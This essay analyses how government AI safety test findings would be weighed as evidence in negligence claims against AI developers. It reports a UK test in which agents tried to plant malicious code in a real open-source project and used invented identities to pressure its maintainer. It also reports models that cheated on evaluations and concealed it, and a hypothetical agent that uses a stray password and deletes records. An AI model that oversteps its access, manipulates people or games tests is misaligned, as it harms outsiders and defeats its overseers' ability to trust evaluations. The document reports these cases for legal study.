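None of this deference applies directly to the haulage case, because nobody there is challenging a decision by CAISI. An official report is just one item of evidence. *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944) is a sensible guide to how much weight the report deserves, although the Supreme Court was considering an agency's legal opinions in that case. The justices looked at how thorough the agency had been, how good its reasoning was and whether it had been consistent over time.

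### The Surgeon General's advisories

The US Surgeon General can issue an advisory, a public statement that draws attention to an urgent health problem, but cannot license or ban a social media platform. The 2023 advisory on social media and young people's mental health warned of serious risks but also called for more research. Both sides have used it in the litigation against social media companies.

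New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance. A jury decided the deception claim in March 2026 and imposed $375 million in penalties. A judge then tried the nuisance claim without a jury. He found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 6 August 2026).

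Each side had put its own copy of the 2023 advisory in evidence. Meta could point to the pages that describe many influences on mental health, including genes, family, neighbourhood and social policy. The state relied on a passage about features that keep people on a platform, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and visible "like" counts. The judge used both and also cited a second advisory, from 2026, which warned that screen use is most likely to harm children when companies design products to increase use.

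But he did not rest causation on the advisories. He described the Surgeon General's warning as consistent with what witnesses had told him, and those witnesses supplied most of the detail. A psychiatrist described the children she treats, and school staff testified about Instagram in their classrooms. Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, used the medical literature and a 2023 survey of the state's students to estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. The advisories contain nothing so specific about New Mexico, and a passage stating that a feature has "the potential to encourage excessive use" establishes at most that the feature is a hazard.

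The advisories also added little evidence of what Meta knew. The judge relied mainly on the company's own documents, including an internal report showing that by 2018, five years before the first advisory, Meta was aware that some of its features were "addictive-like". A claimant with such documents has little need for an official warning to prove notice.

The judge ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots, and warnings on the platforms, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. He also ordered Meta to pay $567 million. Meta has said it will appeal. Even if the findings survive appeal, the judge made them to decide how to abate a nuisance across a whole state, whereas the haulage firm has to prove what caused one loss.

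### When no agency has made a finding

Two courts hearing social media cases have rejected versions of the defendants' argument that a claim must fail because no official body has recognised the danger.

In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl had to decide which of the claimants' experts could testify. She relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), about a railway worker who died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after years of breathing diesel exhaust. The trial judge in *Garner* had excluded the family's experts because no study had found that diesel exhaust causes this cancer, and an IARC monograph seemed to disclaim the link. The California appeal court reversed, holding that inferring causation from the studies is not unreliable "simply because IARC or another agency has not yet done so". It reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should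 not lose because the literature is incomplete.

But Kuhl also discussed a diabetes drug case in which the court excluded an expert who had relied on a single trial. The trial had found more hospital admissions for heart failure, but the researchers warned that this might be a false positive and needed confirmation. An expert who based an opinion about AI agents on one preliminary government test, and ignored the institute's caveats, would risk exclusion on similar grounds.

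In the federal litigation, Meta argued that its denials of addictiveness could not be false because "social media addiction" does not appear in either main manual of mental disorders, the World Health Organization's or the American Psychiatric Association's. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to end the case on this ground. One reason was that the association's manual dated from 2013, and researchers had studied social media for more than a decade since. The association itself had defined the term more recently.

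The haulage firm's developer can argue that neither CAISI nor UK AISI had identified its agent's behaviour as a danger, and this has some value on foreseeability. But the official bodies test only a small part of what companies sell, so the lack of a warning about a particular product is weak evidence that it is safe.

### An agency that changes its mind

In 2012 a court upheld the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and the agency then relied on the finding for over a decade. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal it. The EPA argued that the Clean Air Act had never authorised it to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change. It also argued, drawing on a new report from the Energy Department, that the science was less certain than the agency had thought.

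Five researchers known for doubting mainstream views of climate change wrote that report at the invitation of the energy secretary, Chris Wright. More than 85 scientists published a detailed rebuttal, and the National Academies concluded in September 2025 that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. Environmental groups sued the Energy Department over how it had set up the group, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the department had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires official advisory groups to hold open meetings and have a balanced membership.

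The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 and also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then it had dropped the scientific argument and relied on its reading of the Clean Air Act. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal that month in the federal appeals court in Washington. Under *Loper Bright*, the judges owe no deference to either the EPA's new reading of the Act or its earlier one.

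A litigant who cites the repeal as evidence that greenhouse gases are harmless would therefore misdescribe it, because an agency can conclude that it lacks the power to regulate them without finding them harmless. The 2009 finding also remains good evidence of what the government had concluded, and what companies could have known, at the time.

If a party offered the Energy Department's report under the exception for public records, the other side would also object that the department broke the law in producing it and that an official had chosen authors with known views. Those facts bear directly on the report's trustworthiness, regardless of the quality of its science.

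Reversals can also hurt the companies they are meant to help. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that states could not bring federal nuisance claims over power stations' emissions, because Congress had given the EPA authority over the subject. If the EPA lacks that authority, companies have a weaker defence against such claims. An AI company that lobbies against a federal regulator might also weaken its own defence, since a state court has less reason to reject a claim on this ground when no agency has authority over the subject.

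If CAISI changed its position, a judge would likewise want to know whether it had new test results, a new method, or new instructions from ministers or the White House. She could learn little about the model from an unexplained withdrawal. The original report would still show what a developer could have read before the withdrawal.

### What would give AI findings legal force

The tests that CAISI and UK AISI run have none of the legal effect of an EPA label. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that neither federal officials nor the leading AI companies are legally required to listen to CAISI. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but its results apparently had little influence. The controls got their legal force from the department's power over exports, which covers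 who may receive a model but not how carefully its developer must test it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into statute and order a study of whether it should leave NIST and have more authority. The House science committee took up the bill in the last week of June 2026, and it will lapse if it has not passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. The bill would mostly give CAISI's present work a more secure legal basis. In court, its main benefit would be making it harder to deny that a CAISI test is a legally authorised investigation. That would help with admissibility but would not create a presumption that the test is right.

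The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further and would have CAISI license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to engage a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. By the summer of 2026 the sponsors had not introduced the full draft. Transformer reports that it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because its preemption provision was so broad, although the sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

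Under *Durnell*, the wording of that provision would matter more than the quality of the audits. Monsanto won because it had to use the approved label and because a clause barred states from requiring anything different. A developer that may ignore its auditor has no comparable obligation, so without a strong preemption clause the audit would only be evidence, though it could hurt the developer. If an auditor recommended a live-internet test and the developer declined to run one, the haulage firm would have proof that the developer had notice of the risk and rejected a specific precaution.

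States could take a more direct approach by making certification a legal defence. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate. Supporters of such schemes say that developers will submit to serious outside checks only if they get legal certainty in return. But developers may choose the most lenient certifier, and an injured third party may lose because of a certificate she had no chance to contest. A presumption of reasonable care that a claimant can rebut is a better compromise than a complete defence, because it rewards the developer but still lets the claimant show that the certifier never tested for the failure in question.

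A state legislature can turn NIST guidance into a defence without any change to NIST. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses a defence to negligence claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, and NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework is on the list. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, protects companies that substantially comply with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. That protection applies only against enforcement by the state attorney general under the statute, so it would not affect the haulage firm's negligence claim.

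### British and European legislation

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Two years later, ministers had turned to the inspection powers proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Those powers would make official findings better evidence, because UK AISI or another body could examine the system that caused a loss, as air accident inspectors examined the Tiger Moth, without depending on the developer's goodwill. Unless Parliament also said how courts should treat the results, a judge would weigh them like any other evidence.

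The EU's AI Act gives scientists a more formal role by creating a panel of independent experts who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then classify the model as one with systemic risk, which obliges its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An alert does not bind a civil court, but it influences litigation indirectly, through any duties that follow from it and the consequences of breaching them.

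Such breaches may help claimants under the revised Product Liability Directive, which requires them to show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the directive now expressly covers software and AI systems, whereas the British equivalent probably does not cover software supplied on its own. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

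The defendant can rebut all of the directive's presumptions. A court must presume a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

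An official finding could help establish the breach of a safety requirement, but fewer requirements apply for now. Clyde & Co report that the EU has postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems built into other products. A voluntary best-practice document from the network of AI institutes is not a mandatory requirement, so departing from it would not trigger the presumption.

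Under the state-of-the-art defence, the developer escapes liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Interpreting the earlier directive in 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the defendant or its industry knew. A published UK AISI report about agents and stray passwords would plainly be accessible. The International AI Safety Report could help the developer. It warns that dangerous capabilities may escape testing, which supports an argument that nobody could have found this defect. The revised directive also takes account of the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating its agent may have to keep up with official findings after the sale.

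The haulage firm cannot use any of this, even in an EU country, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made causation easier to prove in negligence claims over AI, including claims by companies, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The firm would have to rely on the ordinary negligence law of the country whose courts hear its case.

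## Whether the AI bodies are independent and their findings can be checked

No statute makes a court accept a test by CAISI or UK AISI, so the test's weight depends on how much the judge trusts it. The opposing lawyer will ask who could have changed or withheld the result, who supplied the model, and whether anyone else can repeat the work. Both institutes have found these questions harder to answer since spring 2026.

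### Political control of CAISI

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of the company was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST has been acting head since.

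During Fall's short tenure, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the department had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the president's AI action plan. Fall said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential. The same month, the department took the section describing the three new agreements off its website without explanation.

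On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

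The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but members of Congress from both parties took the report seriously. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA should help deal with the security risks of leading models, but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers and testing organisations build on open results.

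CAISI has continued to publish some work since the reported instruction. NIST lists three model assessments from that period: the joint test of Kimi K3, and tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from another Chinese company, Z.ai. The centre has also continued to issue guidance, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, overstates the change when it says the centre "has stopped publishing its research". None of the three listed assessments is of an American model, although the Kimi K3 test used some for comparison.

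CAISI's assessments of Chinese models may be incomplete too. In a letter published in August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in these models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration had told CAISI to study both subjects in its action plan. If a recent CAISI report does not mention censorship, a judge should not assume that the testers found none.

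### What CAISI's silence is worth

The developer of an agent might argue that CAISI had tested the underlying model and never warned anyone about it. The strength of that argument depends on what CAISI would have done with a bad result. Suppose CAISI published 90% of the dangers it found. It would then be silent about 10% of the dangerous models it tested and all of the safe ones, so silence would be ten times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If CAISI publishes nothing about American models, silence is equally likely in both cases and is not evidence either way.

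Rule 803(10) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence has a similar condition. A party can use the absence of a public record to prove that something did not happen only if a public office regularly kept records of that kind.

Selective publication also distorts comparisons. CAISI's recent reports cover the weaknesses of Chinese models much more than those of American ones. Even if every result is accurate, the reports together are poor evidence that an American model is safer.

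Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help criminals choose which model to use. But this does not explain CAISI's publication choices well, because it still publishes hacking results for Chinese models that anyone can download. Officials could reply that they have more reason to protect information about American systems.

By autumn the White House was taking closer control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence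 and perhaps money. None of these reports alleges that anyone has falsified a test.

CAISI's technical competence is much harder to attack. Transformer reports that few offices in Washington are thought to match its technical staff, who include Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment at OpenAI. Budd called its staff a "trusted resource" for American AI companies, and OpenAI had asked the government to strengthen the centre a week before the Journal's report. Developers understand testing well and would be reluctant to give unreleased models to people they thought incompetent. A claimant might answer that companies also like a tester that cannot regulate them. Transformer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their own documentation for several recent models, credit UK AISI, but not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities.

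A judge could therefore accept that CAISI ran a particular test well and still doubt that the public has seen everything the centre found.

### UK AISI inside the British government

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for ministers, as CAISI's do. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). No statute protects the institute's freedom to publish.

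A court could treat UK AISI's reports as independent even though it is part of a government department. The air accident inspectors whose report the English courts admitted in the Tiger Moth case also belong to a department, and Lord Justice Clarke called their report independent. But regulations govern how those inspectors investigate and report, and UK AISI has no comparable rules.

The institute's record of independence is better than its legal position. Ministers are not known to have told it to stop publishing, and it has criticised named American models, including GPT-6 Astra. According to The Straits Times, it told the Prime Minister in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations", an uncomfortable message for ministers.

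UK AISI chooses what to release, however. Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations of named models when the institute had also tested 22 models that it did not name. UK AISI has since published results for several more named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. A developer still cannot treat the lack of a published warning as proof that a model is safe.

### Access that a developer can refuse

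Both institutes need the cooperation of the companies they test. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The two had worked closely until then, with Anthropic giving government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

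A possible explanation emerged two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "Because they're American companies". By 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had secured a reversal. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" while it relied on other people's technology (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). UK AISI therefore depends on the American government as well as on American companies for access to these models.

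This dependence could affect findings in two ways. The institute might soften a report to keep a developer's goodwill, or it might be unable to test something that matters. There is some evidence against the first. On 28 September, days after the news of the White House's request, UK AISI published its critical findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Limited access to a model can restrict what an institute is able to analyse. In a July study of how models behave during tests, UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one part of the analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. A lawyer should ask for the access agreement for any official test, since its terms may show why the report omits something and whether the developer could comment on a draft or ask for changes.

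Research partnerships raise a milder concern than fees. The AI Security Institute works with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it has published research with Anthropic on how attackers can corrupt training data. A court that treats the institute as neutral between one of these companies and a claimant should know about their shared work. Judge Pointer dealt with a similar problem in the breast implant litigation by keeping the expert and letting the claimants question him. That solution works less well for an institute whose staff may never have to testify.

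The International AI Safety Report depends less on developers because it reviews research and does not test models. A company could stop commenting on the drafts, but it could not block a new edition.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong, and the institute then had to investigate an incident in which it was involved. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing an old simulated network with a new one. They ran seven models on the networks, 122 times in all, with access to the live internet and with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off.

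In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm but accepted that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided.

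UK AISI openly acknowledged its own part in this. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July because nobody was monitoring the runs live. Staff discovered it through a general security alert and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute admitted that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

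The institute informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and published its account about a week after the alert. A 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute also promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and said METR would conduct an independent review. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported.

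Anthropic first responded by calling for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It later said that failures in both the security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, according to Ticong, and it paused some external cyber tests. Anthropic had also found four incidents in tests built by an outside partner, where a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions said it was offline. The company said it would assess the transcripts of the UK test as well.

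UK AISI had an obvious interest in blaming the model, and Anthropic had one in blaming the test. Both conceded much that counted against them, which makes their accounts more believable on those points. The conflict of interest would probably not keep UK AISI's report out of an American court, since *Rainey* allowed the Navy's report on its own crash into evidence. But if the project's maintainer sued the institute, a judge would have to treat everything in the report except those concessions as a defendant's account of its own accident.

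### Whether an opponent could repeat the work

The most convincing way to check a test is to run it again. NIST (2024) published a joint American and British evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model that provided much of what others would need to do this. It described the agent's design, the number of attempts, the scoring, the review of transcripts and the treatment of uncertainty. The American hacking tests used Cybench, a public set of tasks.

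Other tests use tasks that the institutes keep secret, such as two of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Publishing the tasks could spoil the test or help an attacker. Courts often let an opposing expert examine confidential material under a protective order, but this material would belong to a government body that is not a party to the case. In an American case, UK AISI would also be outside the country.

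An expert who runs the same tasks might still get a different score. UK AISI has found that models can solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a laboratory that allows more could report a higher capability than the expert without either making a mistake. An expert who wants to challenge the original result would have to use the same amount of computing power or explain the difference.

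Classified results are worse for litigants, who may not be able to see them at all. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians on board. The government could similarly try to withhold results from tests under Executive Order 14409. If an official statement rests on results that nobody in the courtroom may see, the judge has little basis for giving it weight against evidence that both sides can examine.

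Commercial models also change, and a developer can update or withdraw one within weeks of a test. The public could never use Mythos 5 in the configuration that UK AISI tested in July. Open-weight models avoid much of this problem because anyone can keep the exact files. An expert can run DeepSeek V4 Pro today and compare the scores with CAISI's. The effect of the halt on publication is therefore perverse, because CAISI still reports on the models that outsiders can most easily test themselves but says little about the American models for which its special access matters most.

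### Models that cheat in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a different weakness on 21 July 2026, a week before the security alert. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task does not permit, with or without intent to deceive. Every model the institute checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted. The Decoder gives rates from about 8% to 14% of runs. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor could have missed some cheating.

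Models did not reliably admit to cheating afterwards, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, but the institute expects their methods of cheating to become harder to detect.

If a model cheats on a test and nobody notices, its score may credit it with a skill it doesn't have. A developer could use this possibility to challenge a test that makes its model look dangerous. UK AISI says that staff read the transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This review is a sensible precaution, but the other side cannot confirm it without seeing the transcripts. The institute also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so testers outside government face the same problem.

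### How the institutes answer

UK AISI has given outsiders many of the tools needed to examine its methods. It published Inspect, its testing software, in 2024. In October 2026 it added Transect, which helps readers follow an agent's work and check interpretations of it against the transcript. Safety non-profits around the world use the institute's tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so a litigant should be able to find an expert who knows them. The expert would still need access to the tasks and transcripts.

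Joint tests let each institute catch the other's mistakes, but they produce only one set of results. Separate tests of the same model are better evidence. On hacking tasks, UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI, using benchmarks from five fields, put the model about eight months behind. The two figures measure different things, but they are close enough to give a judge some confidence that neither institute invented the gap. Different methods are an advantage for this kind of cross-check, although Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of a common one.

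UK AISI also disclosed mistakes in its own tests, both in the incident report and in the cheating study, which describes a task that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. An opposing lawyer could ask many questions about these mistakes, but the institute's disclosure of them is also a reason to believe it when it says that a test went as planned.

The table below rates the three bodies on the trustworthiness factors that American judges use, based on the record up to early December 2026. It also rates them on whether anyone else can check their findings, which matters particularly for AI tests.

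| Factor | UK AISI | CAISI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptness | Strong: published its account of the July incident within about a week | Fair: quick to test Chinese models, but no recent public assessments of American ones | Fair: yearly editions and occasional updates in a field that changes monthly |
| Skill | Strong: a large technical staff with experience of many models, despite the errors in July | Strong: respected specialists, though few of them | Strong: more than 100 expert contributors |
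| Hearing | Weak: no formal hearing for developers or injured people | Weak: no formal hearing either | Weak: companies and civil society can comment on drafts, but nobody can question witnesses |
| Freedom from bias | Fair: does not test for lawsuits, but needs developers' goodwill and had a stake in the July incident | Weak: White House officials reportedly decide what it may publish | Fair to strong: the writers control the text, but the British government commissioned it and UK AISI helps run it |
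| Openness to checking | Fair: public tools and detailed reports, but some secret tasks | Fair for open-weight models, weak for American models whose results are unpublished or classified | Strong: an expert can read the published studies it cites |

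## How the findings would count in a negligence claim against an AI developer

Official findings can affect a negligence claim only if the parties use them. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites university studies, newspaper investigations and a papal encyclical in its 309 paragraphs, but it does not mention UK AISI, CAISI or the International AI Safety Report. The closest it comes is a reference to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, cited through an American child advocacy group.

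In the negligence count, Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT adequately or to warn people of the risks. To show that the company knew of the danger, the state quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". The state also alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating a later model, GPT-4o, when proper testing would have taken months, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time.

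Other claimants rely on what OpenAI's staff knew. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a warning from the company's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Plaintiffs suing over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's investigators had judged the suspect's conversations a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police. They say the company's global affairs team overruled the investigators, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

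Two web searches found no pleadings that cite the International AI Safety Report or CAISI. The searches did not cover judgments or the suits that other states filed in October, so these sources may still have been cited in court. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the report a "litigation risk map" in a commentary also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Claimants who have a company's internal documents, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta, hardly need a public warning to prove notice. The chatbot cases also concern self-harm and violence, while CAISI concentrates on hacking and weapons. The haulage firm has no such documents, and its loss is much closer to what the institutes test.

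### The taskforce's legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 is the best guide to how an English judge might approach the firm's claim. The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find the statement persuasive even though it does not bind them.

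The taskforce treats harm from people misusing AI differently from harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously. Freshfields explains that the taskforce compares misuse to a stabbing, for which the maker of the knife is not usually liable. The haulage firm's developer cannot use this comparison, because nobody misused the agent. According to Mandagere, the taskforce compares autonomous acts to those of children, whose own decisions do not usually break the chain of causation. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the statement means that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

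The developer is not liable if acts "of the kind in question" were unforeseeable, so a lot depends on how broadly the judge describes the kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in while a boy was playing there, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps. In 2026, a judge who describes the agent's act as using access that nobody had given it would probably find it foreseeable, but one who describes it as searching the web for a stranger's password might not.

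According to Clyde & Co, paragraph 62 of the statement calls for expert evidence on the standard of care, which is what a reasonable professional would have done. If a system learned its behaviour from data, its developers may not understand how it works. Mandagere reports that in that case the taskforce would examine the data the developers gave the system and how they tested its outputs. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the draft statement, adds the design of guardrails to these factors.

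According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the draft noted that AI can find unexpected ways to reach an objective. A developer can argue that it could not have predicted the particular route its agent took. But if everyone in the field knows that models take unexpected routes, a careful developer should plan for them by restricting what the agent can access.

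The International AI Safety Report is less confident than the taskforce that existing law can cope. It says harms "can be difficult to trace to specific design choices", as quoted by Hogan Lovells. The taskforce itself accepts that "liability gaps" may emerge over causation, according to the Law Gazette. A judge can treat the report's statement about tracing harm as expert evidence, but should give little weight to its opinion on whether the law is adequate.

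### The firm's claim in England

Suppose the developer finished testing in March 2026 and started selling the agent in April, and the agent deleted the firm's records in mid-September. The firm offers three documents:

- a passage from the International AI Safety Report, published in February, which states that it is "challenging to foresee or confidently rule out specific failures";
- an imaginary UK AISI test, published in June, in which the model inside the agent completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten runs;
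- the best-practice document that the network of AI institutes published in July, which advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions of actual use.

The developer replies that the model passed a government test before release. Each item would probably carry about this far:

| Item | Notice | Standard of care | Causation | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February passage | Fair: in time, but general | Fair for limiting access, weak for any particular test | Weak, and may help the developer | Strong, for either side |
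| June model test | None at release, fair afterwards | Fair for restricting an agent already on sale | Fair on ability, weak on tendency | Fair: one institute's result |
| July guidance | Weak: describes a method, not a danger | Weak to fair: not written for developers or agents | Weak | Fair on testing methods |
| Developer's government test | Weak defence, and may prove notice | Fair evidence of care | Fair if the testers looked for this behaviour | Fair on the same condition |

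The dates matter because the developer made two decisions, to start selling the agent in April and to keep it running until September. Only the February passage could have influenced the decision to release it. The June test and July guidance are relevant to whether the developer should have then restricted or withdrawn the agent. The firm would have to show that the developer still owed a duty after release. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to have assumed such a duty if it has already issued updates to deal with risks.

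Between the June test and September, the developer had about three months to respond. If the agent had deleted the records on 1 July, the developer would have had days or weeks. A finding published in October could not prove notice, but it could still support causation, because the danger existed before anyone reported it.

The firm can argue that the July guidance should be treated as older than its publication date, because it drew mainly on the NIST draft, which was public before the agent went on sale. But a preliminary draft is weak evidence of what careful developers were already doing. UK AISI's October guidance was at least written for developers, but it came out after the deletion.

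The February passage is general, and how much that matters depends on which precaution the developer omitted. If the firm alleges that the developer should have run a live-internet test, it has to explain why a careful developer would have chosen that test from the hundreds it might have run, and the passage gives no reason. The firm would have to show much less if it alleged that the agent could log in to any server on the internet, which is a better allegation than the one its expert started with. A company that cannot rule out specific failures has a reason to limit the damage from all of them, and a list of permitted servers costs little.

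The June test evaluated this specific model, but it measured what the model could do, not how likely it was to do it. It still shows that from June the developer was selling a product whose underlying model could sometimes break into a company network, which is another reason to restrict the agent's access.

The developer would argue that any risk the February edition left out was unknown at the time. If the edition did not mention agents using passwords they came across, for example, the developer would say that nobody knew they did this. But any review leaves things out, and the firm could rebut the developer by citing a single experiment, published before April, that showed agents doing it.

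The documents help least with causation. The server's logs should show what the agent did, so the firm hardly needs an official finding to prove that the agent was capable of it. It is harder to establish whether proper testing would have revealed the behaviour, but the experiments that the taskforce suggests can help.

Suppose the firm's expert gives a preserved copy of the agent the same locked file many times, and it uses the password in one run in ten. The probability that a tester would see this at least once in *n* runs is

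1 − 0.9ⁿ

which passes 50% at the seventh run. A judge could easily find that a careful developer would have run such a test seven times. If the agent used the password only once in 1,000 runs, the developer would have needed 693 runs to have an even chance of seeing it. The firm would then have to prove that reasonable testing went that far. It would also have to show that the developer would have acted on the result. The way the developer dealt with earlier faults is better evidence of this than any official report.

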